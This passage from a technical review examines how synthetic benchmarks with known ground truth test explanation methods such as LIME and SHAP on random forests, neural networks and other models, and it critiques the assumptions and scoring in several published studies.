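Zhou and colleagues also take into account that a missing mark can be informative. Suppose positive images have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom. A model may classify an image as negative because the top is blank. In that case, an explanation that highlights the blank area is correct. Zhou and colleagues therefore count every region where a mark could appear.

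They tested this on photographs of similar bird species, with $r=0.5$ and five kinds of mark: watermarks, blurring, noise, and changes in brightness or hue. Of 100 networks, 70 exceeded 95% test accuracy. For these networks, the researchers expected nearly all of the attribution to fall inside the marked region. None of the five explanation methods, which included LIME and SHAP, consistently came close. SHAP did best, placing on average 69% of its attribution inside regions that covered 40% of the image. A random explanation would place 40% there.

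The expected 100% seems too strict for some of these marks. A network can recognize a brightened patch by comparing it with its surroundings, in which case the pixels outside the patch act as suppressors and should receive some attribution. This is much less of a problem for a watermark, which a network can recognize without using the surroundings.

A second experiment, with text, is less open to this objection. The researchers gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. A network reached over 97% accuracy, so it must have used the articles. The researchers then examined its attention weights, which determine how much each position in the text contributes to the final calculation. Some researchers treat these weights as attributions. Articles received 8.6% of the attention, only slightly more than their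 7.9% share of the words, so the weights were a poor guide to the words the network depended on. This may be because the network had already mixed information from neighboring words before it applied the weights, so it could have picked up an article's effect at the next word.

In *Data Staining*, Sippy, Bansal and Weld (2020) change labels without altering the inputs. They choose two words at random and give all reviews containing them the label that is less common among those reviews. They then train a classifier and check whether an explanation of the reviews whose labels changed includes the two words among the most important. They tested five types of classifier, including random forests, on reviews of films, phones and books.

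Before grading any explanation, they required the classifier to agree with the new rule on at least 90% of the affected reviews in held-out data. The rule flips at least half of those reviews, so a classifier that passes must give the new label to at least 80% of the flipped ones. But passing doesn't prove that the classifier uses both words, because one that looked only for the first word would agree with the rule on every affected review. It would make mistakes on reviews that contain the first word without the second, but if those are rare, its overall accuracy would barely drop.

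In most comparisons on the more complex classifiers, LIME and SHAP did worse than a simple greedy method, which removes the words that change the output most. On single decision trees, LIME and SHAP did better. Sippy and colleagues explained only 50 reviews for each of five random rules per dataset and classifier, and they caution that the ranking may not hold for other kinds of data.

They also acknowledge that a classifier might use a word that always accompanies one of the chosen words, in which case an explanation that correctly named the substitute would lose points. They repeat the test with new words, assuming that such bad luck affects all explanation methods equally. That assumption fails for a method that spreads credit over correlated words, because it would often include the chosen word even when the classifier used only the substitute. It would then score better than a faithful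 method, and repeating the test would not remove this advantage.

### Models whose contributions are known

Another response is to explain a model whose workings are known exactly. Akhavan Rahnama's proposal to test explanation methods on logistic regression is one example. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, extend the idea to models with curves and interactions, as long as the output is a sum of separate terms. Take the invented model

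$$F(x) = 2x_1 + x_2^2 + x_3x_4$$

For the input (1, 3, 2, 5), the terms contribute 2, 9 and 10. The 10 belongs to $x_3$ and $x_4$ jointly, so the researchers add up the credit an explanation gives these two features and compare the total with 10.

They generated 2,000 such formulas at random and explained them with LIME, SHAP and three other methods. Explanations generally got worse as the number of features and interactions grew. They also trained models with this structure on real data about house prices, criminal defendants and credit applicants. They measured errors by cosine distance, which is 0 when two sets of attributions are proportional and 1 when they are unrelated. SHAP's average error was at most 0.003 on the three datasets. LIME's was between 0.06 and 0.19 for neural networks and between 0.71 and 0.95 for generalized additive models, which add up smooth curves.

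The function each model computes is known, but the comparison still depends on how a contribution is defined. SHAP measures how far a term is from its average, and the researchers add the average back, which gives 9 for $x_2=3$. LIME fits a slope, which they multiply by the feature's value. A line fitted closely around $x_2=3$ has a slope of 6, so LIME's contribution would be 18. The slope correctly describes how the output responds to small changes in $x_2$, but the contribution calculated from it is counted as having an error of 9. Some of LIME's poor result therefore comes from converting slopes into contributions.

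Grouping features also hides some errors. An explanation that gave all 10 points to $x_3$ and none to $x_4$ would still score perfectly. If every feature in a model interacts with the others, all features form a single group, and any explanation with the right total gets a perfect score. This would be a serious problem for most random forests, because a single tree can combine many features. Carmichael and Scheirer recognize the problem and report a separate measure of how closely the groups match.

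Zhang and colleagues set the weights of a neural network by hand. Their main network, which has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, counts the pixels of each color in an image of colored patches and names the most common color. Every colored pixel has the same influence on its color's count. LIME gives every pixel in a region the same score, so its results on this network depended on how a separate program first divided the image into regions. LIME failed the researchers' test with one such program and passed with another, even at a stricter threshold.

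*XAI-Units* similarly pairs each of its synthetic tables with a handcrafted model of perfect accuracy. Results from such models may not apply to trained ones, and Zhang and colleagues admit that theirs doesn't fully resemble a trained network. A failure is therefore more informative than a success, because explaining one model wrongly is enough to refute a claim that a method works for any model, while explaining it correctly proves little about other models.

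### Measuring the trained model

The third response keeps the trained model and takes the ground truth from interventions on it, so the result describes the model even if it learned the wrong rule. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues applied this to a time-series classifier with an F1 score of only 0.63. (F1 combines precision and recall, and its maximum is 1.)

Interventions can create inputs unlike anything in the training data, and the model may respond to them unpredictably. Zhang and colleagues built this problem into a version of their color-counting network. They ranked explanation methods twice, first by how well they matched the known attributions and then by a common test that adds pixels to an image in order of their supposed importance. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.42 for the original network, but only 0.02 for the version that reacted unpredictably to unfamiliar colors.

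Miró-Nicolau and colleagues design their data so that altering an example always produces another possible example. For images, they build on a set of cartoon birds whose training data already include birds with missing parts. For tables, they restrict each feature to the values 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, and alter an example by lowering a feature by 0.01.

The three-feature network discussed earlier comes from their tabular test, where the label is 1 if

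$$0.5\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_1\right)+0.25\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_2\right)+0.125\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_3\right)>0.6$$

and 0 otherwise. They call this rule ssin-2c. The network has three layers of 128 neurons, learned from about four million examples and reached an F1 score of 0.98.

The accuracy of roughly 98% is weak evidence of how much the network relies on $x_3$, which has the smallest weight. If the inputs are spread evenly over the grid, a classifier without $x_3$ could still be right about 93% of the time, so the network's accuracy guarantees only that $x_3$ affects about 5% of its predictions. The interventions measure the network's response to each feature directly.

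The full results show how far each explanation overlaps with these measurements:

| Method | Similarity to the ground truth |
|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.980 |
| LORE | 0.784 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.636 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.601 |
| LIME | 0.560 |

The gradient's high score is almost built in. For a step of $h=0.01$,

$$f(x)-f(x-h\,e_j)\approx h\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}$$

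where $e_j$ means that only feature $j$ changes. The left side is the ground truth, and the right side is the gradient times a constant, which disappears when the scores are compared as shares. The gradient would get a nearly perfect score for any smooth model.

LIME set features to zero instead, which can change the importances considerably. For example, if a model outputs the sum in the rule itself, lowering each feature slightly at the input (0.9, 0.5, 0.1) gives the three features 21%, 47% and 33% of the importance. The sine curve is nearly flat at 0.9, so a small change in $x_1$ has little effect. Setting each feature to zero gives 72%, 26% and 3%, because this removes the whole contribution of $x_1$. Both sets of percentages are exact for this model, but their overlap is only 0.49.

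The other results fit this explanation. Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, Kernel SHAP and LIME all compared the input with zeros and scored between 0.56 and 0.64. LORE, which explains a prediction using generated inputs near the original, scored higher. The test is good evidence that LIME with these settings doesn't describe the effects of small changes, but not that it misreports which features the network depends on.

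The result also depends on how agreement is measured, as Akhavan Rahnama warns. On silhouettes of the cartoon birds, the gradient scored higher than LIME on similarity, 0.38 to 0.29. But on a measure of how well an explanation separates relevant from irrelevant pixels, LIME scored 0.93 and the gradient 0.50, which is no better than chance.

Liu and colleagues' benchmark has a similar problem with correlated features. One of its scores compares each attribution with how much the model's output changes when the feature takes values typical for the other features' values. As the correlation rose to 0.99, LIME's score fell by as much as 90%. But at that correlation, a typical replacement differs from the value expected given the other features by only about a tenth of the feature's standard deviation. LIME changes features independently and by much more, so some of the drop probably occurs because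 LIME and the score measure different things.

### From synthetic to real data

The rankings in these benchmarks don't carry over reliably even from one synthetic test to another. SHAPR is a variant of SHAP that accounts for correlations between features. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, its attributions correlated at 0.93 with the ground truth, compared with 0.81 for SHAP. In Carmichael and Scheirer's tests, SHAPR did much worse than SHAP. The results probably differ because Liu and colleagues' ground truth accounted for the correlations between features, while Carmichael and Scheirer's came from the model's formula alone. Someone choosing a method should therefore check how a benchmark defines importance before comparing its rankings.

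The reasons an explanation method fails on synthetic data carry over to real data better than its scores do. LIME fails on XOR, for example, because it averages over samples in which a feature's effect changes direction, and this will happen in any model with similar interactions. Researchers can establish this cause by changing one property of the synthetic data at a time. But synthetic tests don't measure how common such interactions are in hospital records or loan applications, so we can't use them to estimate how often LIME fails there.

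Liu and colleagues try to narrow the gap by imitating real datasets. For a wine dataset, they generated 11 normally distributed features with the same correlations as the real measurements, and labeled each artificial wine according to the most similar real ones. Models trained on the artificial wines and models trained on the real ones received similar explanations on the same real wines. This is encouraging, but a normal distribution reproduces only the correlations between pairs of features. If two measurements were related only above some threshold, the copy would lose that pattern. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is almost certainly a gap between synthetic and real data.

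Zhou and colleagues stay closer to real data by keeping the original photographs or texts and changing only the labels and a small part of each input. They recommend that developers do a dry run before explaining the actual model: plant a known feature in their own data, train a model that must use it, and check whether their explanation method finds it. This seems the most useful of these tests for someone with a particular application, because it uses their own data and type of model. But the result depends on which feature they plant. In the bird photographs, the same method could detect one kind of mark much better than another, so a successful dry run with a watermark is weak evidence that the method would find a subtle difference in brightness between two hospitals' scanners.

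## Experiments with random forests and LIME on synthetic data

In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) ran an early test of the full process, in which a random forest learns from data generated by a known rule and LIME explains its predictions. The rule differs between regions of the data, so the test shows whether LIME identifies the features that matter near a particular point or those that matter across the whole dataset.

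### Features that divide the data

The data have eight features, numbered 0 to 7. A known decision tree uses the first three to divide the data into six leaves. Within each leaf, the label depends on a weighted sum in which three features have a coefficient of 1 and the other five have a coefficient of 0. In leaf 5, for example, features 5, 6 and 7 have a coefficient of 1. The researchers trained a random forest, took one point from each leaf and ran LIME 100 times on each point, recording the three features it selected in each run.

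LIME mostly selected the features that divide the leaves. In leaves 3 to 5, it selected these in place of active features. The researchers then made LIME draw its samples ten times closer to the point in leaf 5, and it selected features 5, 6 and 7 and dropped feature 0. When they repeated the test with gradient boosting, another method that combines trees, the closer samples again led LIME to select the active features, but feature 0 still appeared in some explanations.

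A rough calculation shows why the distance matters so much. LIME drew its samples from a normal distribution with the training data's standard deviation, which is 0.29 for a feature spread evenly over a range of 1. If a point is 0.25 away from a split, about 19% of the samples land on the other side. If three such splits surround the leaf, 47% of the samples fall outside it, where other features decide the label. If the samples were ten times closer to the point, almost none would fall outside the leaf.

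The original explanations may still have described the forest correctly. Moving feature 0 across a split changes which rule applies, which can flip the label even where the feature's coefficient is 0. Zhang and colleagues compared LIME only with the coefficients inside each leaf. Changing feature 0 at each of the six points would have shown where it affected the forest's prediction.

The paper gives no accuracy for the forest trained on synthetic data, so we can't be sure that it learned the rules inside the leaves. It probably learned the one in leaf 5, because LIME uses only the forest's outputs and could hardly have found features 5, 6 and 7 otherwise.

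The printed labeling rule is also missing some detail. It assigns label 1 whenever the weighted sum is at least zero, but the sum can never be negative if the inputs are between 0 and 1 and no coefficient is negative. Every example would then have label 1, and a forest could be 100% accurate without using any feature. The real inputs were probably centered on zero, because a smaller version of the experiment, with four features, assigns each quadrant of a plane to a different leaf, which requires negative values.

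The paper reports that two naive Bayes text classifiers labeled 90.7% and 92.1% of newsgroup posts correctly. For the more accurate one, LIME named relevant words such as "crypto" in one post but uninformative words in another. Naive Bayes classifiers give each word a fixed weight, so comparing LIME's choices with those weights would have shown whether LIME or the classifier was responsible for the uninformative words.

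Zhang and colleagues also trained a random forest to imitate COMPAS. They consider LIME's explanations of it trustworthy because the explanations hardly changed between runs or between two defendants. Their synthetic experiment gives reason to doubt this inference, because LIME repeatedly selected the dividing features in leaves 3 to 5, and these were the wrong features by the researchers' standard.

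Vuk, Ihlo and Behr (2025), in *Provable Recovery of Locally Important Signed Features and Interactions from Random Forest*, report a similar problem with TreeSHAP. In one design, the outcome rises by 1 if features 1 and 2 are both below 0.71, and by another 1 if features 3 and 4 are both below 0.71. Each pair is active for half of all points. They added noise, trained forests of 500 trees and found that TreeSHAP's interaction scores did not single out the pairs that were active for a given point.

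This is at least partly a matter of definition. For a model that computes the rule exactly, the interaction that TreeSHAP measures for a pair is

$$(a-p)(b-p)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are 1 for a feature below the threshold and 0 otherwise, and $p$ is 0.71, the probability of being below it. The result is 0.09 if both features are below the threshold, −0.21 if one is, and 0.50 if neither is. The interaction is therefore smallest exactly when the pair is active, because TreeSHAP measures departures from the average and an active pair is the most common case. Vuk and colleagues define a locally relevant interaction as one whose conditions the point meets. Someone who wants to know which conditions a patient meets needs their definition, but TreeSHAP's low score for an active pair is not a false report about the forest.

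### Weight of evidence

Conti and colleagues compared LIME with both the generating process and the forest. Their seven redundant features mix the three informative ones with noise:

$$X_{\text{red}}=(1-\lambda)\,X_{\text{inf}}W+\lambda\,\mathcal{E}$$

Here $X_{\text{inf}}$ contains the informative features, $W$ the weights that combine them, and $\mathcal{E}$ random noise. The redundant features are exact combinations of the informative ones when the noise level $\lambda$ is 0, and pure noise when it is 1. The researchers trained a random forest, ran LIME 50 times on each of 50 inputs and kept the three highest-ranked features from each run. They then checked how often these were the three informative features, and how often they were the three that the forest ranked highest.

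They turned these counts into a weight of evidence, which measures how far the evidence $e$ raises the odds of a hypothesis $h$:

$$\text{woe}(h:e)=\log\frac{p(h\mid e)}{1-p(h\mid e)}-\log\frac{p(h)}{1-p(h)}$$

The hypothesis $h$ is that a particular set of three features is the relevant one. Its probability given the evidence, $p(h\mid e)$, is the share of LIME runs that return exactly this set. The researchers treat each feature as equally likely to be relevant or not, so the prior probability $p(h)$ is $1/2^3$, or 1/8, and the prior odds are 1 to 7.

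If 40 of 50 runs return the set, the odds rise to 40 to 10, or 4. The weight of evidence is then $\log(4\times 7)$, or 3.33 with natural logarithms. Other counts give these values:

| Runs that return the set, out of 50 | Weight of evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | $-\infty$ |
| 1 | −1.95 |
| 10 | 0.56 |
| 25 | 1.95 |
| 40 | 3.33 |
| 50 | $+\infty$ |

At low noise, LIME's explanations matched the forest's feature ranking much better than they matched the informative features. The mismatch arose because the forest relied on redundant features, which can separate the labels in fewer splits, and LIME's explanations reflected this fairly well. Comparing them only with the informative features would have wrongly suggested that the explanations were inaccurate.

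The two measures converged at noise levels of 0.70 and above, because the redundant features then carried so little information that the forest had to use the informative ones. If the clean combination and the noise both have a variance of 1, the informative features account for 84% of a redundant feature's variance at a noise level of 0.3, 50% at 0.5 and 16% at 0.7.

Once the forest's top three features are the informative ones, both measures count the same LIME runs, so they must be equal even if LIME almost never returns the right set. Their convergence is therefore not evidence that LIME was faithful.

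At noise levels between 0.50 and 0.70, LIME fitted the informative features better than the forest's ranking, which suggests a gap between the forest and the explanation. When the researchers narrowed LIME's kernel at a noise level of 0.65, the two measures moved together. The researchers suggest that the forest's output curves sharply near the inputs and that LIME misses this when its kernel is too wide. Only a LIME setting had changed, so LIME must account for at least part of the mismatch.

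But equal measures are weak evidence that the narrower kernel made LIME faithful. When the two sets differ, a single run can't match both. If 60% of the runs on an input returned the forest's set, at most 40% could return the informative one, and the weights of evidence would be 2.35 for the forest's set and at most 1.54 for the informative one. So if LIME reliably named the forest's top features, the two measures would differ again, and the forest's would be higher.

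### What the matches leave out

The measure counts only exact matches. Suppose the forest's third- and fourth-ranked features are almost equally important, and LIME always returns the first, second and fourth. LIME's explanation then gets a weight of evidence of $-\infty$, the same as an explanation that returns three features the forest ignores. This matters most at intermediate noise, where informative and redundant features are probably close together in the forest's ranking. Conti and colleagues acknowledge that exact matching may be too strict and suggest giving credit for partial matches.

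Infinite values also make the averages hard to interpret. Suppose LIME never returns the right set for 45 inputs and returns it in 10 of 50 runs for each of the other five. The average over the finite values is 0.56, which looks like support for the set, although LIME returned it in only 2% of all runs. The averages mean little without the fraction of values that are finite, which the researchers do report.

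The prior of 1/8 is also poorly suited to an explanation that always selects three of ten features. There are 120 such sets, so a random explanation would return a particular one in 0.8% of runs, not 12.5%. One match in 50 runs is more than chance would produce on average, but its weight of evidence is −1.95. With a prior of 1/120, it would be 0.89. A negative value therefore doesn't mean that LIME did worse than chance. The comparison between forest and generator is unaffected, because changing the prior shifts both measures by the same amount.

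The forest's ranking seems to be one ranking for the whole model, so some LIME explanations that don't match it may still be correct locally. But it would be strange if making LIME more local brought it closer to that ranking, unless the forest used much the same features everywhere. Intervening on the forest at each of the 50 inputs would give a better reference.

The *Titanic* test suggests that LIME's default explanations tend to reflect the model's overall behavior. For 27 of 50 passengers, every LIME run returned sex and ticket class as the top two features. For each of the other 23, more than a quarter of the runs returned this pair, so the weight of evidence was still positive. SHAP's top two features varied more between passengers. LIME's wide default kernel could explain the difference.

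The paper doesn't report the forest's accuracy at any noise level, but accuracy could not have revealed the changes. The redundant features add no information about the label beyond what the informative ones provide, so the best possible accuracy is the same at every noise level. At zero noise, the forest could probably reach that accuracy without the three informative features, since seven combinations of those features are normally enough to reconstruct them.

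### A signal spread over many features

Liang, Rewolinski and colleagues (2025), in *Local MDI+*, tested explanation methods on data in which informative features had many correlated neighbors. They generated 250 examples with 100 features. The first 50 features were correlated with each other, and the other 50 were independent of all the rest. Only the first six features affected the outcome, which was a number rather than a label. They trained random forests and compared the average ranks each method gave to the six signal features, their correlated neighbors and the independent features.

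Under strong correlation, LIME and TreeSHAP both ranked the independent features above the signal features. The independent features have nothing to do with the outcome, but the ranking may still reflect how the forest used the features. At a correlation of 0.99, the highest tested, the first 50 features are almost copies of each other, so each signal feature may get only a small share of the forest's splits. An independent feature has no near-copies, so the splits it gets by chance are not divided this way.

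Chance splits were probably common because the signal accounted for only 10% of the variation in the outcome. No model could reliably explain more than that on new data, and a forest trained on so few examples with so many features will fit a lot of noise. The forests may really have responded more to a typical independent feature than to a typical signal feature. Liang and colleagues compared the explanations only with the generating process, so their result doesn't show whether LIME was wrong about which features the forests used.

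Their own method, LMDI+, ranked the signal features highest at every level of correlation. It takes the splits from the forest's trees, adds the original features and fits a new regression to the real outcomes. It then reports each feature's contribution to this regression, which can correct some of the forest's mistakes. This helps someone looking for the features behind the outcome, but it can hide the forest's reliance on noise from someone checking the forest.

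### Accuracy next to explanation scores

*Data Representing Ground-Truth Explanations to Evaluate XAI Methods*, an early benchmark by Amiri, Weber and colleagues, reports both accuracy and LIME scores, but for neural networks rather than random forests. Its smallest dataset has 54 synthetic loan applications with three features: job status, credit score and debt ratio. An equation determines which applications are accepted. Two networks classified all 54 correctly, but they had been trained on the same applications. On two larger datasets about energy use in transport, the networks reached 97% and 82% accuracy.

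To get reference explanations for the loans, the researchers fitted LIME's type of linear regression to real applications near each case instead of to LIME's altered copies. For a perfectly accurate network, LIME put the three features in the same order as the reference in about 18% of cases and got the second most important feature right in 32%. This was no better than chance, since random orderings would achieve 17% and 33%.

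The network is probably not the cause, because it agrees with the equation on all 54 applications, which cover every combination of values that the researchers considered realistic. The two regressions use different data, since LIME can also create values that no application has. Amiri and colleagues conclude that LIME would improve if users specified which values are possible. That would bring LIME closer to their reference, but a reference based only on realistic inputs may not describe how the network responds to other inputs.

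The reference coefficients can also be unreliable. When the researchers reduced the number of samples from 25 to 5, the reference regressions had too few cases to work with, and between a third and a half of their coefficients were zero. LIME's coefficients happened to be closer to zero than to the earlier reference values, so they looked more accurate, and the average score rose from 0.47 to 0.60.

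Ayad and colleagues report accuracy for random forests and also test LIME. Besides the data in which only the first feature matters, they generated XOR data with two normally distributed features. They report that surrogate-model methods, including LIME, assigned too much importance to irrelevant features. Some of this excess may reflect how the forest used the features, since the forest also gave the irrelevant feature some importance.

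Their XOR results show how much a reference can differ from what a model uses. With uncorrelated features, the forest was 85% accurate and its importance scores were 0.69 and 0.31. The reference gives both features 0.5 because the rule needs both. Suppose the features have means of 0 and 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the label is 1 when exactly one of them is positive. The second feature is then positive 84% of the time, so a classifier can reach 84% accuracy using only the first. The forest's accuracy is therefore hardly any evidence that it used the second feature.

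These assumptions also fit the researchers' results for a single decision tree. A perfect tree that splits on the first feature and then on the second would have Gini importances of 0.47 and 0.53, and the tree they trained had 0.44 and 0.56. The forest probably did worse because its trees could make only two successive splits and may have been limited to one randomly chosen feature at each split. In that case, many trees would have split on the same feature twice. An explanation that credited both features equally would match the reference but misdescribe this forest.

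The reference is also doubtful when the features are correlated. At a correlation of 1, the second feature equals the first plus a constant, so either one alone determines the XOR label, but the researchers still count both as necessary. In the data where only the first feature matters, they give the second an importance equal to its correlation with the first. At a correlation of 0.9, the shares are 53% and 47%. But their decision tree was 100% accurate and used only the first feature, so a faithful explanation of it would be far from the reference.

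In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) used real census data, whose generating rule is unknown, but measured accuracy and computed LIME and SHAP explanations for the same forest. The forest predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 with an accuracy of 86.3% and an AUC of 0.914. Always predicting "no" would have been right 76.4% of the time, so this accuracy guarantees only that about 10% of the predictions depend on the features.

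Patel then replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age group before passing it to the same forest, using six groupings. The AUC never fell below 0.909, and the predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of the 120 people whose predictions Patel explained. Yet between 45% and 94% of the 120 kept their predicted class while SHAP's attribution for age changed by more than its usual random variation. LIME's coefficient for age changed by more than its usual random variation in only two of the six groupings. But LIME's explanations varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's when nothing had changed, so this doesn't make LIME more robust.

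The changes in SHAP values may not have been errors. Patel proves that explaining the forest with grouped ages gives exactly the same SHAP values as explaining the original forest after replacing the ages of both the person being explained and the people in the background data. One grouping replaces every age in the oldest third, from 44 to 90, with 67. A faithful explanation should often change when the forest receives a different age, even if the forest's AUC barely changes.

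### Explaining the rule itself

Researchers can partly separate the forest's errors from the explanation's by also explaining the rule that generated the labels. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* does this with a method that detects interactions between features. The method found every interaction and no false ones when applied directly to the true functions, but when it was applied to trained models, between 86% and 91% of the pairs it ranked highest were real interactions. Since the method was the same, training probably introduced most of the errors. Trees can introduce such errors because their output changes in steps, which can look like an interaction even between features whose effects simply add up.

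Ayad and colleagues likewise calculated explanations for both the true rule and the trained model. The same comparison would help explain the results of the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. If LIME selected the dividing features when it explained the labeling rule itself, the forest could not be the cause. If LIME selected the active features for the rule but not for the forest, the forest might have learned a different rule, or LIME might handle the forest's stepwise predictions poorly. Only measurements on the forest itself could distinguish between these two possibilities.

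## Whether explanations improve as accuracy rises

When a model has learned more of the true rule, an explanation method can report more of that rule. Explanations should therefore match the rule better as accuracy rises, and several experiments have found that they do. It is harder to say how close the connection is, and whether the explanations also describe the model better.

### Strings from a grammar

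Yalcin and colleagues, who found that LIME and SHAP disagreed about the mushroom forest, also tested both methods on data with a known rule. Each example is a string of symbols, and each position is a feature. A grammar, or set of replacement rules, generates the strings. In their worked example, the grammar's final step writes pairs of digits, with one rule each for 00, 11, 01 and 10. A string is positive if the grammar used any of these four rules more than twice.

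The string 11000000 consists of the pairs 11, 00, 00 and 00. The grammar used the rule for 00 three times, so the string is positive, and the correct explanation is the last six digits. The string 11000110 consists of 11, 00, 01 and 10, so it is negative. Since the repeated pair can be anywhere in the string, no fixed set of positions determines the label.

The researchers score an explanation by the share of its $k$ highest-ranked positions that belong to the correct explanation. They explain only positive strings that the forest classified correctly.

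Random picks can do well on this measure. In 11000000, six random picks would score 75% on average, because six of the eight digits are correct, and even the worst possible choice would score 67%. The main experiments used strings of 20 to 35 symbols and required more than six or eight repeats. If each rule produces two symbols, the correct explanation covers at least 14 of 20 symbols (70%) or 18 of 35 (51%), and random picks would average at least those scores. With one-symbol rules, these minimums would be halved. The paper doesn't report this baseline, so it is hard to tell how far LIME was above chance.

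In one experiment, Yalcin and colleagues varied the number of rules in the grammar and trained random forests on 10,000 strings from each grammar. The correlation between AUC and explanation score was 0.62 for SHAP and 0.46 for LIME. SHAP scored 37% higher than LIME on average.

But grammars with more rules made the strings harder to classify and also lowered the explanation scores. Depending on the length of the strings, the number of rules had a correlation of −0.76 to −0.95 with AUC and −0.88 to −0.97 with SHAP's score. Two quantities that follow a third this closely would have a correlation of about 0.8 with each other even if nothing else connected them. These figures are for averages over many grammars, so the comparison is rough, but the number of rules alone could account for the 0.62.

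Lower chance levels may also explain part of the fall in explanation scores. When more rules compete for space in a string, the winning rule probably exceeds the threshold by less, so the correct explanation is shorter and random picks score lower.

A second experiment avoids this problem by using the same grammars with between 1,000 and 5,000 strings. As the datasets grew, AUC and SHAP's score both rose, while LIME's score stayed about the same. This is better evidence that SHAP's explanations improve as the forest learns the rule, and it suggests that something other than the forest limited LIME's score. A likely cause is that LIME samples features independently, which rarely preserves the many repeats that made the original string positive.

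### Direction and strength

Wang and colleagues studied whether explanations improve with accuracy because many researchers rely on that connection. They reviewed 181 business papers that used SHAP or LIME and found that 42.5% interpreted the explanations as facts about the data, for example by concluding that a feature makes customers more likely to leave. The share was 16.1% among the 56 papers in leading journals, which implies about 54% among the other 125.

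To test whether such conclusions are justified, they generated 81 datasets of 5,000 examples each. The datasets had 10, 20 or 30 features and up to ten squared terms and ten interactions. In two thirds of them, one feature was correlated with another, either perfectly or with a coefficient of 0.5. They then compared explanations with the rule in two ways.

Direction alignment measures whether an explanation gets the sign of an effect right. The researchers change one feature of an example and check whether its attribution moves in the same direction as the true outcome. For SHAP, they recalculate the Shapley value after the change, and for LIME, they use the sign of the coefficient. The score is the share of changes where the directions match, so guessing would give about 0.5.

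Strength alignment compares two rankings of the features by importance, one from the explanation and one from the rule. It is their Spearman rank correlation,

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{M(M^2-1)}$$

where $M$ is the number of features and $d_j$ is the difference between feature $j$'s two ranks. The maximum is 1. A high score can hide a serious mistake. If an explanation of 20 features moves the most important one down to 11th place and leaves the others in order, the sum is $10^2+10=110$ and the score is still 0.92.

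The reference ranking is also not fully independent of the method being tested. For LIME, Wang and colleagues obtained it by applying LIME to the true rule. If LIME makes the same mistake on the rule and on the model, the rankings still agree and the score doesn't reflect the mistake. A method that ranked features alphabetically would get a perfect 1. LIME's strength alignment therefore shows whether LIME explains the model and the rule similarly, but it can't reveal LIME's own errors. SHAP's reference also comes from applying SHAP to the rule, though this is less of a problem for someone who accepts Shapley values as the definition of importance.

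For the best model on each dataset, both methods did well on average, and SHAP did better than LIME. But on the worst datasets, SHAP's strength alignment and LIME's direction alignment each fell to about 0.5, which for direction is no better than guessing.

To measure the effect of accuracy, the researchers used XGBoost, a popular gradient boosting program, to train 12 models on each dataset, three in each five-percentage-point range of test accuracy from 70% to 90%. SHAP's direction alignment rose by an average of 0.104 with each five-point rise in accuracy, or about 0.31 from the lowest range to the highest. That is a large difference on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

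This is stronger evidence than the correlation from the grammar experiment because each dataset had models at all four levels of accuracy, so differences in complexity between datasets can't explain the trend. However, the evidence comes from a single type of model, and none of these models was more than 90% accurate.

Wang and colleagues conclude that high accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for explanations to match the data. Whether it is necessary depends on why accuracy is low. Their 81 datasets had very little noise, so a model with 72% accuracy had learned the rule badly. But if whether a mushroom is poisonous depended only on odor, and 30% of the labels were wrong, a model that had learned the odor rule perfectly would agree with only 70% of the labels. A faithful explanation of that model would still identify odor. In a separate demonstration with simulated app downloads, their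 model was only 72% accurate, which they attribute mainly to noise in the outcome. Similar models reached at least 98% with less noise.

### Equally accurate models

Their evidence that accuracy is not sufficient comes from samples of the Rashomon set, the set of models that predict about equally well. For each dataset, they took the ten best models they could find, all within three percentage points of one another in accuracy, and ranked each model's features with SHAP. In one extreme case, a dataset with 20 features, the same feature ranked first for one model and 11th for another. On average, a feature's highest and lowest ranks differed by about 10% of the number of features, or two places out of 20.

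Correlation between features was the main cause of misalignment, even though each dataset had at most one correlated pair. Real datasets often have many such pairs.

Some of this misalignment was unavoidable, because the labels did not contain enough information to recover the rule. The generator gave each feature a random coefficient between −1 and 1, and in a third of the datasets one feature was an exact copy of another. Ignoring squared terms and interactions, suppose the two copies have coefficients of 0.9 and −0.4. Because the copies are always equal, they affect the labels only through the sum of their coefficients, 0.5. A model that gives each copy a coefficient of 0.25 would predict as well as the true rule. A faithful explanation of this model would show a positive effect for both copies and would lose points for the one whose true coefficient is negative.

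Wang and colleagues suggest a practical check: train several equally accurate models and see whether their explanations agree. They measured agreement between explanations by the average rank correlation between the models' feature rankings, and agreement between predictions by the share of examples to which two models gave the same label. These are the correlations of both measures with alignment:

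| Explanation method | Agreement between | Correlation with direction alignment | Correlation with strength alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Explanations | 0.326 | 0.792 |
| SHAP | Predictions | 0.344 | 0.088 |
| LIME | Explanations | 0.217 | 0.695 |
| LIME | Predictions | 0.131 | 0.023 |

Agreement between explanations was a good indicator of whether the ranking of features matched the rule, but a poor indicator of whether the directions did. Agreement between predictions was almost no help in judging the ranking.

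The check works best when the models' mistakes are independent, because rankings that scatter widely around the true one also differ from each other. It can't detect a mistake that all the models share. For example, if the data include the sum of two true features, tree-based models will all tend to rank the sum first, and their agreement will be misleading.

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared the SHAP attributions of models that gave the same predictions, making 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets. In 35.4% of them, the rank correlation between the attributions was below 0.5. Attributions were mostly similar among tree-based models but often differed between tree-based and linear models. In one example, XGBoost and logistic regression both rated a defendant as high-risk, but the main reason was prior convictions for XGBoost and age for logistic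 regression.

Agreement among ten boosted-tree models is weaker evidence than agreement among ten models of different types. Wang and colleagues searched over nine algorithms, but several were versions of gradient boosting.

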